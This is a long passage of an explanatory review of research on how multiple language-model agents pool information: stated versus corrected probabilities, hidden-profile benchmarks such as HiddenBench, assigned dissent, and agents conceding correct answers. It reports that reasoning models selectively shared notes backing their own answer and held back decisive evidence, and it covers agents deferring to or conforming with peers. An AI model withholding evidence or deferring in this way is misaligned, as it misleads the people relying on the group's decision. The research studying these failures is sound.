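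The positive weights also matter. If α₁ were zero, A would have to open with 50% whatever its first bit was, so B couldn't recover the bit and the chain would never start. The same problem arises in the units example. Probabilities convey the facts here only because each combination of facts produces a different number.

### Correcting biased numbers

Language models rarely report exact probabilities. Shi and colleagues model two common faults together. Let p_k be the probability an agent ought to report in round k and p_{k−1} the number its partner has just sent. The agent actually reports

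p̂_k = 1/2 + c(p_k − 1/2) + λ(p_{k−1} − 1/2).

If c is above 1, the agent is overconfident. If λ is above zero, its report is pulled towards its partner's last report, which is a numerical form of deference. With c = 1.2 and λ = 0.4, B in the example should reply 0.55 to A's 0.70 but reports 0.64. Suppose A still infers B's bit correctly but builds on the reported figure, subtracting 0.10 for the third term. A then ends at 0.54 and picks the wrong action. On average over B's two possible bits, this bias removes about two thirds of the improvement in squared error that the second round should bring.

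The agents need *conversation calibration*, the condition that the agreement results of Collina, Goel and colleagues rely on. It requires an agent's replies to be calibrated separately for each number its partner might just have sent. In every round k, this means Pr(claim is true | p̂_k, p̂_{k−1}) = p̂_k, where p̂_k is the agent's reply and p̂_{k−1} is the number its partner just sent.

Ordinary calibration is weaker. Suppose an agent says 70% in 200 cases and the claim is true in 140 of them, so the agent is calibrated. In 100 of those cases, its partner had just said 90%, and the claim was true in 90. In the other 100, its partner had just said 40%, and the claim was true in 50. Because the agent ignored the information in its partner's number, its 70% was 20 points too low in the first group and 20 points too high in the second.

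To repair biased numbers, Shi and colleagues collect conversations for which they know the right answer. They then fit a function that takes the agent's stated number and the partner's previous one, and returns a corrected probability. In the example, action 1 turns out to be right 55% of the time when A has said 0.70 and B has replied 0.64, so the function learns to replace 0.64 with 0.55. In effect it solves the equation above for p_k:

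p_k = 1/2 + [(p̂_k − 1/2) − λ(p_{k−1} − 1/2)] / c.

The function needs the partner's number as an input because the same stated figure can correspond to different true figures. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, a stated 60% corresponds to a true 50% if the partner had just said 70%, and to a true 70% if the partner had just said 30%. Shi and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the function recovers the exact p_k for any λ and any c above zero.

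If c is zero, the report contains only the partner's own number, and no correction can recover the evidence it leaves out. The method also needs past conversations with known answers. Forecasters eventually get those, and so do programmers with good tests, but two agents making a one-off design decision don't.

### Half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, designed a task that suits this question well. Two agents each received a copy of a 6 × 6 maze with about half the cells hidden, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents talked freely for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted their route from the transcript. The score was the share of the distance to the goal that the agents had covered.

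Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, each in three ways: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of itself. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps on their own. Almost all did worse in pairs, and small models trained to imitate larger ones often had the largest drops.

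Many of the failures were misunderstandings about where things were. In one exchange between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first, because the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order. OpenAI's o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the cells it couldn't see. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did.

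In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reused the maze to compare kinds of message. They first tested small neural networks trained on the task from scratch. The networks solved more mazes in each of four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but stopped improving when they exchanged verdicts. When the researchers distorted the probabilities using the equation above, the networks solved far fewer mazes. Correcting the probabilities, with the partner's previous message as an input, recovered nearly all of the loss.

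They then tried four of OpenAI's language models on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. The agents exchanged four rounds of messages before every move.

| Model | Stated probabilities compared with verdicts | Corrected probabilities compared with stated ones, after four rounds | Passing on full responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Slightly better | Success at least doubled | Near zero |
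| GPT-5.4-nano | Similar or worse | Success at least doubled | Near zero |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Similar or worse | Success at least doubled | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Similar or worse | Success at least doubled | Not tested |

Asking a model to state its probabilities therefore did little by itself. Shi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities by asking the model the same question ten times and counting the answers. This worked about as well as the correction for GPT-4.1-mini, but no better than asking once for GPT-5.4-nano.

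The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because the mazes all run from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A correction fitted to the correct answers can gain a lot just by learning never to recommend up or left. Shi and colleagues checked for this with a crude rule that replaced the model's probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever the model favoured up or left, and otherwise left them unchanged. For GPT-5.4-nano the rule did about as well as the fitted correction, so most of the gain had little to do with one agent learning from another's uncertainty. For GPT-5 the correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which is weak evidence that corrected probabilities carried useful information between language models. Even with the correction, the language models stayed far behind the small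 trained networks.

The near-zero result for full responses is the most surprising in the table, since such a response could include anything the agent knew, and GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of these mazes when it has the whole map. But the set-up made conversation difficult. The models were told to hurry, each agent saw only its partner's latest response, and a single wrong move ended the maze. The shortest possible route takes ten moves, so a pair that gets 80% of its moves right would finish only about 11% of mazes. In Davidson and colleagues' study, pairs could read back over the whole conversation and got credit for part of a route. Their scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that agents can make real progress on this task in free language, at least when one of them sets up the conversation well.

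### Documents without numbers

InfoDelphi, a July 2026 forecasting system by Li, Tao and colleagues, is nearly the reverse of what Shi and colleagues propose. Three agents running on GPT-5.4-mini estimate the probability of an event, such as a player being traded before a deadline. Each question comes with up to 20 documents. All the agents see the most relevant half, and software divides the other half among them as private evidence. Each agent makes a forecast and writes down its reasons, citing documents. Each agent then receives the others' reasons and the full text of every document they cited, but not their probabilities, and forecasts again. The system averages the second forecasts.

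It then moves the average towards 30%, because the model tends to overestimate how likely events are. It moves an average above 30% half of the way there, and an average below 30% a fifth of the way.

The case for dividing the documents rests on a formula for how similar the agents' errors are. Let ρ be the weight of the shared documents in an agent's error, which the study identifies with the share of documents that all the agents see. Let σ²_pub and σ²_priv be the variances of the errors that come from shared and private documents. If those errors are independent, the correlation between two agents' errors is

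ρ²σ²_pub / (ρ²σ²_pub + (1 − ρ)²σ²_priv).

If half the documents are shared and the variances are equal, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. Averaging three forecasts then removes a third of the error variance. If all the documents are shared, the correlation is 1 and averaging removes none of it.

The formula gives the similarity of the errors but not their size, and an agent that reads fewer documents should make larger ones. The study also has a more detailed model, in which each document adds an independent error and an agent averages over what it has read. In that model, if three agents share half the documents and divide the rest equally, each reads two thirds of the total. The average of their forecasts, before they exchange anything, has an error variance 25% higher than that of one agent that reads everything. So lower correlation can't by itself explain why dividing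 the documents would beat giving them all to every agent. For that to happen, language models must also have some other problem when they read everything.

One possible explanation is that a single vivid document misleads all the agents at once. In one case, agents estimated the probability that the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "Nervous" on a television show, and the documents included a recent interview in which she had used the word. She didn't say it on the show, but three agents that had read everything ended their debate at 68%. In the divided group, two agents started at about 70%. The third started at 22% and argued that an interview shows little about one particular broadcast. After reading that argument, the other two dropped below 30%.

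Li, Tao and colleagues score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. InfoDelphi scored 0.1575 on 250 questions from the betting site Polymarket (a set they call PolyGym), compared with 0.1815 for the best rival method, a 13% improvement. On 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX, it scored 0.2006 compared with the best rival's 0.2433, an 18% improvement. The best rival on both sets was a debate between three agents that had all read all the evidence and exchanged reasons and probabilities.

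Some of that lead comes from InfoDelphi's final adjustment towards 30%, which the debate lacked. When Li, Tao and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the debate, its scores improved to 0.1650 and 0.2064. InfoDelphi still led by about 5% and 3%, but these differences were no longer statistically significant. When neither method used the adjustment, InfoDelphi led by about 9% on both sets.

The study also removed parts of the system one at a time. These are the scores before the final adjustment:

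| Documents | What the agents exchange | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Reasons and cited documents | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Divided | Numbers only | 0.1687 | Not reported |
| Divided | Nothing | 0.1698 | Not reported |
| All shared | Reasons and cited documents | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| All shared | Reasons and numbers | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |

Li, Tao and colleagues conclude that private evidence is what matters, because on PolyGym only the bottom row is significantly worse than the top one. But the agents in the bottom row had both read all the documents and seen each other's numbers, so either could explain the gap. The agents in the fourth row had also read everything, but the numbers were hidden from them. On PolyGym they did about as well as the agents with divided documents, so private evidence made almost no difference. On FutureX, hiding the numbers barely helped, and dividing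 the documents accounted for nearly the whole gain. These results are too inconsistent to predict which of the two would matter on a new set of questions.

The table is also weak evidence against sending numbers when agents have different documents. Numbers alone did 0.004 worse than reasons and documents, which wasn't a significant difference. The difference between the full exchange and no exchange wasn't significant either. The clearest evidence against sending numbers is from PolyGym, where agents that had all read the same things did worse when they saw each other's numbers. This matters because it is common to send numbers along with reasons. The prompt in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), another forecasting study, gives each agent the others' rationales and percentages.

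Individual questions show more clearly what is lost when agents share only probabilities. One question was whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by 30 November 2025. The two had met in Alaska in August, before the question opened. Two agents took reports of that meeting as a yes and gave 97%. The third had read documents that treated the meeting as already over, and gave 3%. If the agents had exchanged only those figures, the average would have been 66%, and the first two would have had no way to learn that they were thinking of the wrong meeting. After reading the third agent's reasons, they checked the dates in the documents and dropped to 7% and 8%.

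Checking the documents doesn't help if every agent misreads them in the same way. Another question was whether Starbucks would use the phrase "Comparable Sales" in a call with investors. The company's documents have "Comparable Store Sales", which didn't count. All three agents missed the difference and stayed above 90%.

### Why the advice differs

The two studies compared numbers with different alternatives. In the maze, a full response was one agent's description of a map that its partner couldn't see. InfoDelphi delivered the documents along with the reasons, so the receiving agent could check a claim against its source. The maze result therefore counts against describing evidence under difficult conditions, but it doesn't show how well agents do when they receive the evidence itself.

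Shi and colleagues also assume that a message must be much smaller than what its sender has seen. This is realistic for a large code repository but not for their maze. A half-map is 36 characters long, not much longer than a list of four probabilities, so an agent could have copied it into a message. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest this would have worked for most models, since about two thirds of those they tested did not do significantly worse with two half-maps than with one complete map.

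When messages must be short, agents can often save space by asking for what they need. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of up to 64 repair decisions and another agent the error code to look up, and limited their messages to 64 tokens in total. When software sent as many rows as would fit, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the agent with the code spoke first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. Gemma-4-E4B did no better this way, because the question never arrived in 32 of 50 exchanges. The final reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the question and the right row.

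How easily agents can share evidence also depends on what kind it is. An agent can simply quote a sentence from a news report, because it is in ordinary English. To describe maze cells, agents must first agree on a notation, and readings from a robot's sensors may mean nothing to an agent without the same sensors. In such cases a probability has an advantage, because both sides know what it refers to.

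Although their advice differs, both studies found the models' raw numbers unreliable and got better results by correcting them against known outcomes. Shi and colleagues correct every message, while Li, Tao and colleagues correct only the final average. On FutureX, correcting the average improved the score by 0.021, almost as much as the 0.022 difference between InfoDelphi and the debate before it.

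If anything, the theory in the previous section suggests the opposite advice. A route through a maze is open only if every cell along it is open, and the cells are split between the agents. Their evidence therefore looks more like complements, for which probabilities work badly. Several news reports about one event are more like substitutes, for which probabilities work well. So the recommendations more likely reflect how each study set up its messages than any difference between mazes and forecasts.

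For two agents working on code, sending evidence looks like the better default. A message like "Line 40 of the schema file stores cents" is short, both agents can read it, and the receiver can open the file and check. The case for sending evidence is weaker when only one agent has permission to see the source. If only agent B can query the production logs, agent A has to trust B to copy out the relevant lines.

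### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would need to vary them one at a time on a single task. The task should give each agent private evidence and have an exactly calculable pooled answer, with one version where the pieces of evidence are substitutes and another where they are complements. The agents would send verdicts, raw probabilities, corrected probabilities, reasons, or the evidence itself.

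| What to vary | What to expect if it explains the conflicting advice |
|---|---|
| The space allowed for messages | Evidence overtakes corrected probabilities as soon as it fits |
| Whether the agents share a notation for their evidence | Free-text messages fail without one and work with it |
| Whether software corrects the numbers | Corrected numbers match evidence for substitutes, but still fail for complements |
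| Whether the receiver can open the cited source | Reasons help much more when it can |

The experiment would need a record of which facts reached the receiver, as well as a fully informed agent for comparison. The record would distinguish facts that never arrived from facts that the receiver misused. Chu and Shen kept such a record. When Qwen3.5-27B agents discussed the 60 deliveries within a 64-token limit, the final answer was wrong in seven cases. Each time, a relevant fact was missing from the messages, and the model answered correctly once it had all the facts. The errors therefore came from what the agents sent, and the researchers traced them to an allowance that left the first speaker too little room.

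Two small additions to the existing studies would be informative. One would give InfoDelphi's agents each other's reasons without the documents. The other would add an exact copy of the partner's half-map to the prompts that Shi and colleagues used. If GPT-5.4-nano then came close to the 85% it scores with the full map, its failure with full responses would have come from how the agents described their mazes, and the maze result would no longer support sending probabilities instead of evidence.

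## Why facts known to one agent go unsaid

Sending evidence works only if the agent with the decisive fact mentions it. People in meetings often don't mention such facts. To study this, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985, a task in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and the group succeeds only if its members mention what each of them alone knows.

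A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised by Babu and colleagues, covers 25 years of experiments on human groups in which some facts were shared and others were private. The groups talked about the shared facts much more than the private ones, and they found the right answer significantly less often than people with full information.

A fact known to one agent often goes unsaid partly because fewer agents can mention it. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Preferences make this worse. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people also looked for confirmation of the option they had liked at the start.

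### The evacuation task

Li and colleagues turned the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a benchmark for language models. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village threatened by floods and must choose where to evacuate.

| Who knows it | Fact | How it looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready | Good for West City |
| Everyone | A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers | Good for East Town |
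| Everyone | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where the school is usable but lacks privacy | Lukewarm for North Hill |
| Everyone | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill | Bad for North Hill |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge still works |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water | Matters only if the river is already high |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Help may be coming |
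| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Could be anywhere |

The right answer is North Hill. The river level and the dam together mean the bridge is about to flood, which rules out West City. The truck and the fire together mean nobody can get through the tunnel, which rules out East Town. The mudslide covers only the trails, so the driveway to North Hill is still open.

The river level and the dam are complements, as are the truck and the fire. Each private fact looks minor to the agent that has it, so the agent has little reason to mention it ahead of the shared facts. The agents also don't know that their information differs, whereas in the half-map maze an agent could at least see which cells it was missing.

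Li and colleagues gave this task and two other handmade ones to GPT-4.1 and to 96 people in groups of four. The people chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for right answers.

| | Own facts, before discussion | After discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed about half the gap for people and just under a third for the model.

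### Results across 15 models

HiddenBench has 65 tasks: the three handmade ones, five adapted from experiments on people, and 57 written by GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose the 57 from 200 candidates, keeping those that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. This makes it unlikely that a group fails because the task is too hard, at least for models as good as GPT-4.1.

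Models varied widely around the averages given earlier, which were 30.1% for groups with divided facts and 80.7% for one agent with all of them. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 67.1% after discussion, a gain of 45 points, and Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0%. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 points below its score with full information. A model's individual performance was a poor predictor of its performance in a group. The GPT-5 models outscored GPT-4.1-Mini when given all the facts, but did little or no better in discussion. All of these models came out in 2025.

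### Where the discussion breaks down

A group could fail because its agents never mention their private facts or because they can't combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues had software add everything an agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so these agents could combine the facts but had not been sharing them. The researchers also tried a "secretary" agent that summarised the discussion after each round. It could only repeat what the others had already said, and it raised GPT-4.1's score to just 24.1%, although Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 71.3%.

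Asking agents to share their facts helped less than forcing them to. Li and colleagues tested several instructions with GPT-4.1 on the three handmade tasks, where it usually scored 23.3%. Telling the agents that their information differed raised the score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% for one agent with all the facts. The standard prompt may be part of the reason, because it calls for messages of one or two sentences, and an agent in the evacuation task has eight facts.

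Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The drop after 20 rounds could be noise, since there were only three tasks. Larger groups did worse overall, with discussion adding 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But each group size had its own tasks, and groups of six gained more than groups of five, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from size.

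The baselines in these experiments are also hard to reconcile. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 88.9% on the three handmade tasks, 17.3% on the 18 tasks that include them, and 55.0% on all 65. For the first two scores to be consistent, it must have scored about 3% on the other 15 tasks, which Li and colleagues picked at random. A random selection would be very unlikely to produce tasks that hard, so the runs probably differed in some other way too. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of any improvement over these baselines. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the baselines, because forced disclosure brought both models close to a perfect score.

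### Newer models

Several groups reran HiddenBench on models from 2026 and found that the problem persists. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October with its reasoning mode off. After two rounds of short messages, the majority vote was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% when the model had all the facts. A string search of the messages found the private facts stated in full in only 1.7% of cases, though it would have missed paraphrases. But the discussions can't have contained much of use, because a copy of the model that read the whole transcript did worse (25.6%) than one that read nothing (35.9%).

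*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) reports more hopeful results from groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents given several ways to communicate.

| How the agents communicated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Posting on a shared message board | 36.9% |
| Debating for two rounds | 68.8% |
| Debating for three rounds, with a hint that the facts are divided | 84.1% |
| Discussing with everyone's facts attached | 88.1% |
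| Passing on only their private facts | 95.9% |
| *One agent with all the facts and an equal token budget* | 94.2% |

The same model went from 37% to 96% depending on the format. In the debates, agents sent conclusions based on partial facts, and their readers adopted these instead of getting the facts they lacked. Attaching all the facts didn't completely solve this, because the accompanying arguments could mislead even an agent that had every fact. Passing on only the facts also used fewer tokens, about as many as six agents working alone, compared with 11 for the three-round debate.

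None of these reruns used the strongest models available in December 2026, so how well those share private facts on HiddenBench is unknown.

Not knowing which facts are private only partly explains why agents leave them unsaid. Mansuri and colleagues told each agent which notes it alone had. In one of their tasks, five agents choose between two job candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings overall. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it counts four to three for the weaker one. Each agent may reveal one note per round. If it reveals the note that supports its own choice, it moves the group further from the right answer, even though two of its three private findings favor the stronger candidate.

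Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models that reason before answering mostly shared notes that supported their own answer and held back notes that pointed to the right one. The much older GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and, although it used that evidence less well, gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off, or down as far as the model allowed, increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it.

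In real work, an agent also has to notice a fact before it can share it. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers and source code, and identified the few facts that each decision needed. When they tested eight models in October 2026, dividing those facts among agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one agent. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in the source documents themselves. HiddenBench mostly doesn't measure this second loss, because it gives each agent a short list of facts at the start.

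### Assigned dissent

If groups agree too early, one possible remedy is to tell some agents to disagree. Li and colleagues tested this with five models on the three handmade tasks, instructing between none and all of the four agents to take an adversarial stance. With one dissenter, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but with two it fell to 34.2%. GPT-5-Mini never found the right answer without dissenters and reached 36.1% accuracy with two. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with a single dissenter.

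These numbers come from very few tasks, but the pattern makes sense. An agent told to disagree will attack the leading answer whether it is right or wrong. This helps a group that would otherwise choose the wrong option and hurts one that would have chosen the right one. A team can't tell which kind of group it has without first testing the model on similar problems.

Mansuri and colleagues studied dissent that agents hold of their own accord, and they offer a simple model of when it can rescue a group. Suppose almost everyone has the wrong answer. With probability c, an agent that has the right one hides it and states the majority's answer instead. Having done that, it comes to hold the majority's answer itself with probability a. When agents do speak up, others reconsider, and this moves the group towards the right answer at a net rate γ. In each round, the share of agents with the right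 answer is then multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

This is above 1 only if c is below γ/(γ + a). For example, with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the right answer spreads only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

On HiddenBench and two of the other three tasks in the study, groups did gain less from discussion the further c was above this threshold. Telling agents to state their honest answer even if everyone disagreed made them hide it less often. That seems better than ordering an agent to dissent, which can make it attack an answer it thinks is right.

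But the model includes only the agents' answers, and it underestimated how often groups with a wrong majority recovered. Those groups recovered when agents shared their private clues. A lone dissenter who says "I still think North Hill" gives the others much less evidence than one who says that the dam is about to release water.

### Asking for facts

Among Li and colleagues' procedures that let agents choose which facts to share, the most successful asks each agent, for two rounds, to share one or two facts that matter for the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes. On the same 18 tasks as before, this raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 72.7% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%. The agents never learned that their information differed.

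The procedure suits HiddenBench particularly well because the instructions for generating its tasks required the private facts to discredit the option that the shared facts favour. An agent looking for a reason the leading option might be wrong will therefore often find its private fact. This would happen less reliably if the private facts were a random mix.

Consilience, the system by Babu and colleagues, decides during the discussion who should speak and what to ask. After every message, each agent gives a probability for each option, and software estimates whether the message added a new fact or repeated an old one. The software then chooses one of four requests:

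- challenge the leading answer
- explain a disagreement
- give a fact that nobody has mentioned
- contribute after staying quiet

The first two requests go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average, and the other two to the agent that has spoken least. When fixed rules chose the request, groups averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 100% with the fixed rules. Removing the request to quiet agents lowered accuracy more than removing any of the other three.

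Consilience also has a narrow statistical guarantee. At each turn, the software tries out every available request and scores the resulting discussion. The score rises with confidence, agreement and new facts, and falls with repetition and length. The guarantee limits how far the proposed request is likely to fall short of the best one by that score, but Babu and colleagues state that it doesn't cover whether the final answer is right. A group could score well by confidently agreeing on a mistake. The trial runs also take a lot of computation, because the agents generate several messages for each one they use. They may not be necessary, since the same fixed rules averaged 84% in a separate test on 15 models without this check.

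A badly designed coordinator can keep facts hidden. In some of Park and colleagues' tasks, a coordinating agent chose which agent would speak and asked it a question. On 59 finance problems, two Qwen3 models did worse this way than when the agents took turns. The gap was 18 points when each agent had one of the necessary facts and 31 points when one agent had all but one of them. The coordinator nearly always called on the right agent, but its question was too narrow, so the agent left out other facts it had. When the researchers replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute", concentrating the facts in one agent no longer significantly widened the gap. In the rounding example, if A asks B only which rule the logs support, B may never mention that the logs come from version 3.

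### When private facts mislead

Agents can score well on HiddenBench by giving priority to whatever only one agent knows, but this rule could be harmful elsewhere. Imel and colleagues tested the rule on the benchmark by scripting discussions in which every fact came up, then showing a Qwen2.5-7B decision maker only some of the facts. It was right 91% of the time with only the private facts and 6% of the time with only the shared ones.

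A follow-up test used 60 new decision problems in which the private facts can be useful, misleading or irrelevant. Notes that kept the rarest facts first led to no higher average accuracy (64.0%) than notes that kept facts at random (64.5%). When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared, as in HiddenBench, the two small models from the main tests reached 90% to 97% accuracy with rarest-first notes. When the misleading facts were private and the useful ones were shared, their accuracy fell to between 18% and 40%.

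A fact that only one agent has is worth sharing because the group can't weigh it otherwise, not because it is more likely to be right. The number of agents who mention a fact is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Imel and colleagues' notes listed which agents had stated each fact, and the decision makers gave extra weight to facts with many names beside them. All the agents had got those facts from the same source, so this resembles the double counting of shared evidence that the formula for pooled odds corrects. In the HiddenBench-like version of the problems, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 72.8% to 97.2%.

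Sharing everything can also bury the facts that matter. In 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave some agents long source documents that contained none of the necessary facts. When all the agents replied at once, the final decision was right 21.2% of the time. Deleting only the messages from the agents with irrelevant documents raised this to 68.9%. Telling agents to share everything could therefore do more harm than good when they have a lot of irrelevant material.

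### Errors left in the shared record

Agents that work together for a while usually build up shared notes, which can contain errors even when the agents answer a question correctly. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from disaster response. The agents correctly answer a question about the north side of an area while their record still contains a false claim about the east side, and nobody notices the error until someone asks about that side.

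Wan and colleagues divided accurate medical and disaster records among agents, then planted false claims in one agent's evidence and in the shared notes. On average across seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models and three sets of questions, the agents answered 64.7% of questions correctly, but scored 43.1% on reconstructing the true record and identified the unreliable agent 14.3% of the time. On one set of medical questions, GPT-5 got 86.2% of the answers right but scored 33.2% on the record. The shared information was enough to answer those questions, so a right answer was little evidence that the agents had exchanged anything useful.

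Dividing the facts among agents caused some of the damage even without false claims. In a version where all the information was reliable, the division cut the score for the record by about 34% but accuracy on the questions by only 7% to 12%, so a benchmark that checks only the answers would miss most of the loss.

The errors mattered once the agents had to use more of the record. When Wan and colleagues asked for broader clinical plans based on records that still contained false claims, 43% of the plans conflicted with those based on the true record. Similarly, A and B could correctly choose half to even but record the wrong version number for the specification in their notes. Their function would work, but the next agent to rely on those notes might write one that doesn't.

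Wan and colleagues' repair method, ReGround, checks the record before anyone answers the question. It looks for pairs of agents whose evidence conflicts, uses the other agents' evidence to decide which of the two to distrust, and removes every shared claim that the trusted agents' evidence doesn't support. Compared with ordinary collaboration, this improved the score for the record by 83% on average and accuracy on the questions by 18%. It also identified the unreliable agent about four times as often, although in the main tests it had the advantage of being told there was exactly one.

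## How an agent gives up a correct answer

An agent that has the right answer can give it up after reading its partner's wrong one, even when its own files settle the question. The usual explanation is that language models are too agreeable, but an agent can also have good reasons to change its mind, and a transcript may look the same either way. To judge whether agents concede too easily, researchers need to know why an agent switched and how many right answers agents would give up even if they had no bias towards agreeing.

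### Four kinds of switch

Suppose agent A has read the specification and favours rounding half up. Agent B writes "The rule is half to even", and A switches to B's answer. At least four things could explain the switch.

| Kind of switch | What A did | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational updating | Judged that B's logs outweigh the specification | A switches when B's evidence is strong and stays put when it is weak |
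| Deference | Took B's answer because B gave it | A switches however weak B's evidence is, but not if the same text comes from a source it has no reason to trust |
| Conformity | Went along because several agents said the same | A switches more often when more agents repeat the answer without adding evidence |
| Skipped work | Never opened the specification, because an answer was already there | A gets the answer right if it has to commit to one before reading B's message |

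An agent that gives up a correct answer for a wrong one hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. When the specification favours rounding half up and the logs favour rounding half to even, half up is still the correct rule in 3 cases out of 15. In those cases agent A starts out right, weighs the evidence properly and ends up wrong.

Switching after a message without reasons doesn't prove deference either. If A knows that the logs point to the correct rule 12 times in 13, B's bare verdict is as strong as the logs themselves, and A should switch. An experimenter can test for deference by weakening B's evidence and telling A how weak it is. If the logs favoured half to even by only 2 to 1, A's 3 to 1 evidence for half up would outweigh them and leave half up with a 60% probability, so an agent that still switched wouldn't be weighing the evidence.

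Being outnumbered can also be a good reason to switch. Suppose three agents are each right two times in three on a question with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. If the other two disagree with one agent, that agent has only a one in three chance of being right. But if the other two have read the same log, the second one's answer adds no evidence, and an agent that gives it full weight is conforming.

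### How many right answers agents would lose anyway

Choi and colleagues offer a simple model of debate as a baseline. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the agent's total count. When an agent hears another agent's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer, regardless of the reasons behind it.

For example, an agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one has a belief of two thirds in the right answer. It then hears from one peer.

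| Peer | Belief after hearing the right answer | Belief after hearing the wrong answer | Expected belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right two times in three | 3/4 | 2/4 | 67% |
| Right one time in three | 3/4 | 2/4 | 58% |
| Right two times in three, and right answers count double | 4/5 | 2/4 | 70% |
| Right two times in three, and wrong answers count double | 3/4 | 2/5 | 63% |

In the top row, the belief goes up or down in any one debate but stays at two thirds on average. A sequence whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's beliefs in their model form a martingale whenever the agents it hears from are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. If the agent has S counts, a share p of them on the right answer, and hears n answers that are each right with average probability p, its expected belief is (pS + pn)/(S + n),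 which equals p, so corrections and capitulations cancel out on average.

The condition holds if the agents start with the same beliefs and all hear each other. It can fail if each agent hears only some of the others, because their beliefs then diverge. It also fails if one agent is better informed than another, as in the second row.

The model explains why a vote is hard to beat. If five agents are each right two times in three and err independently, their majority is right 79% of the time, while debate doesn't change the average agent's accuracy. Debate can also make the vote less accurate by making the agents' answers more correlated. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of effectively independent votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 have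 the equivalent of 1.7 independent votes.

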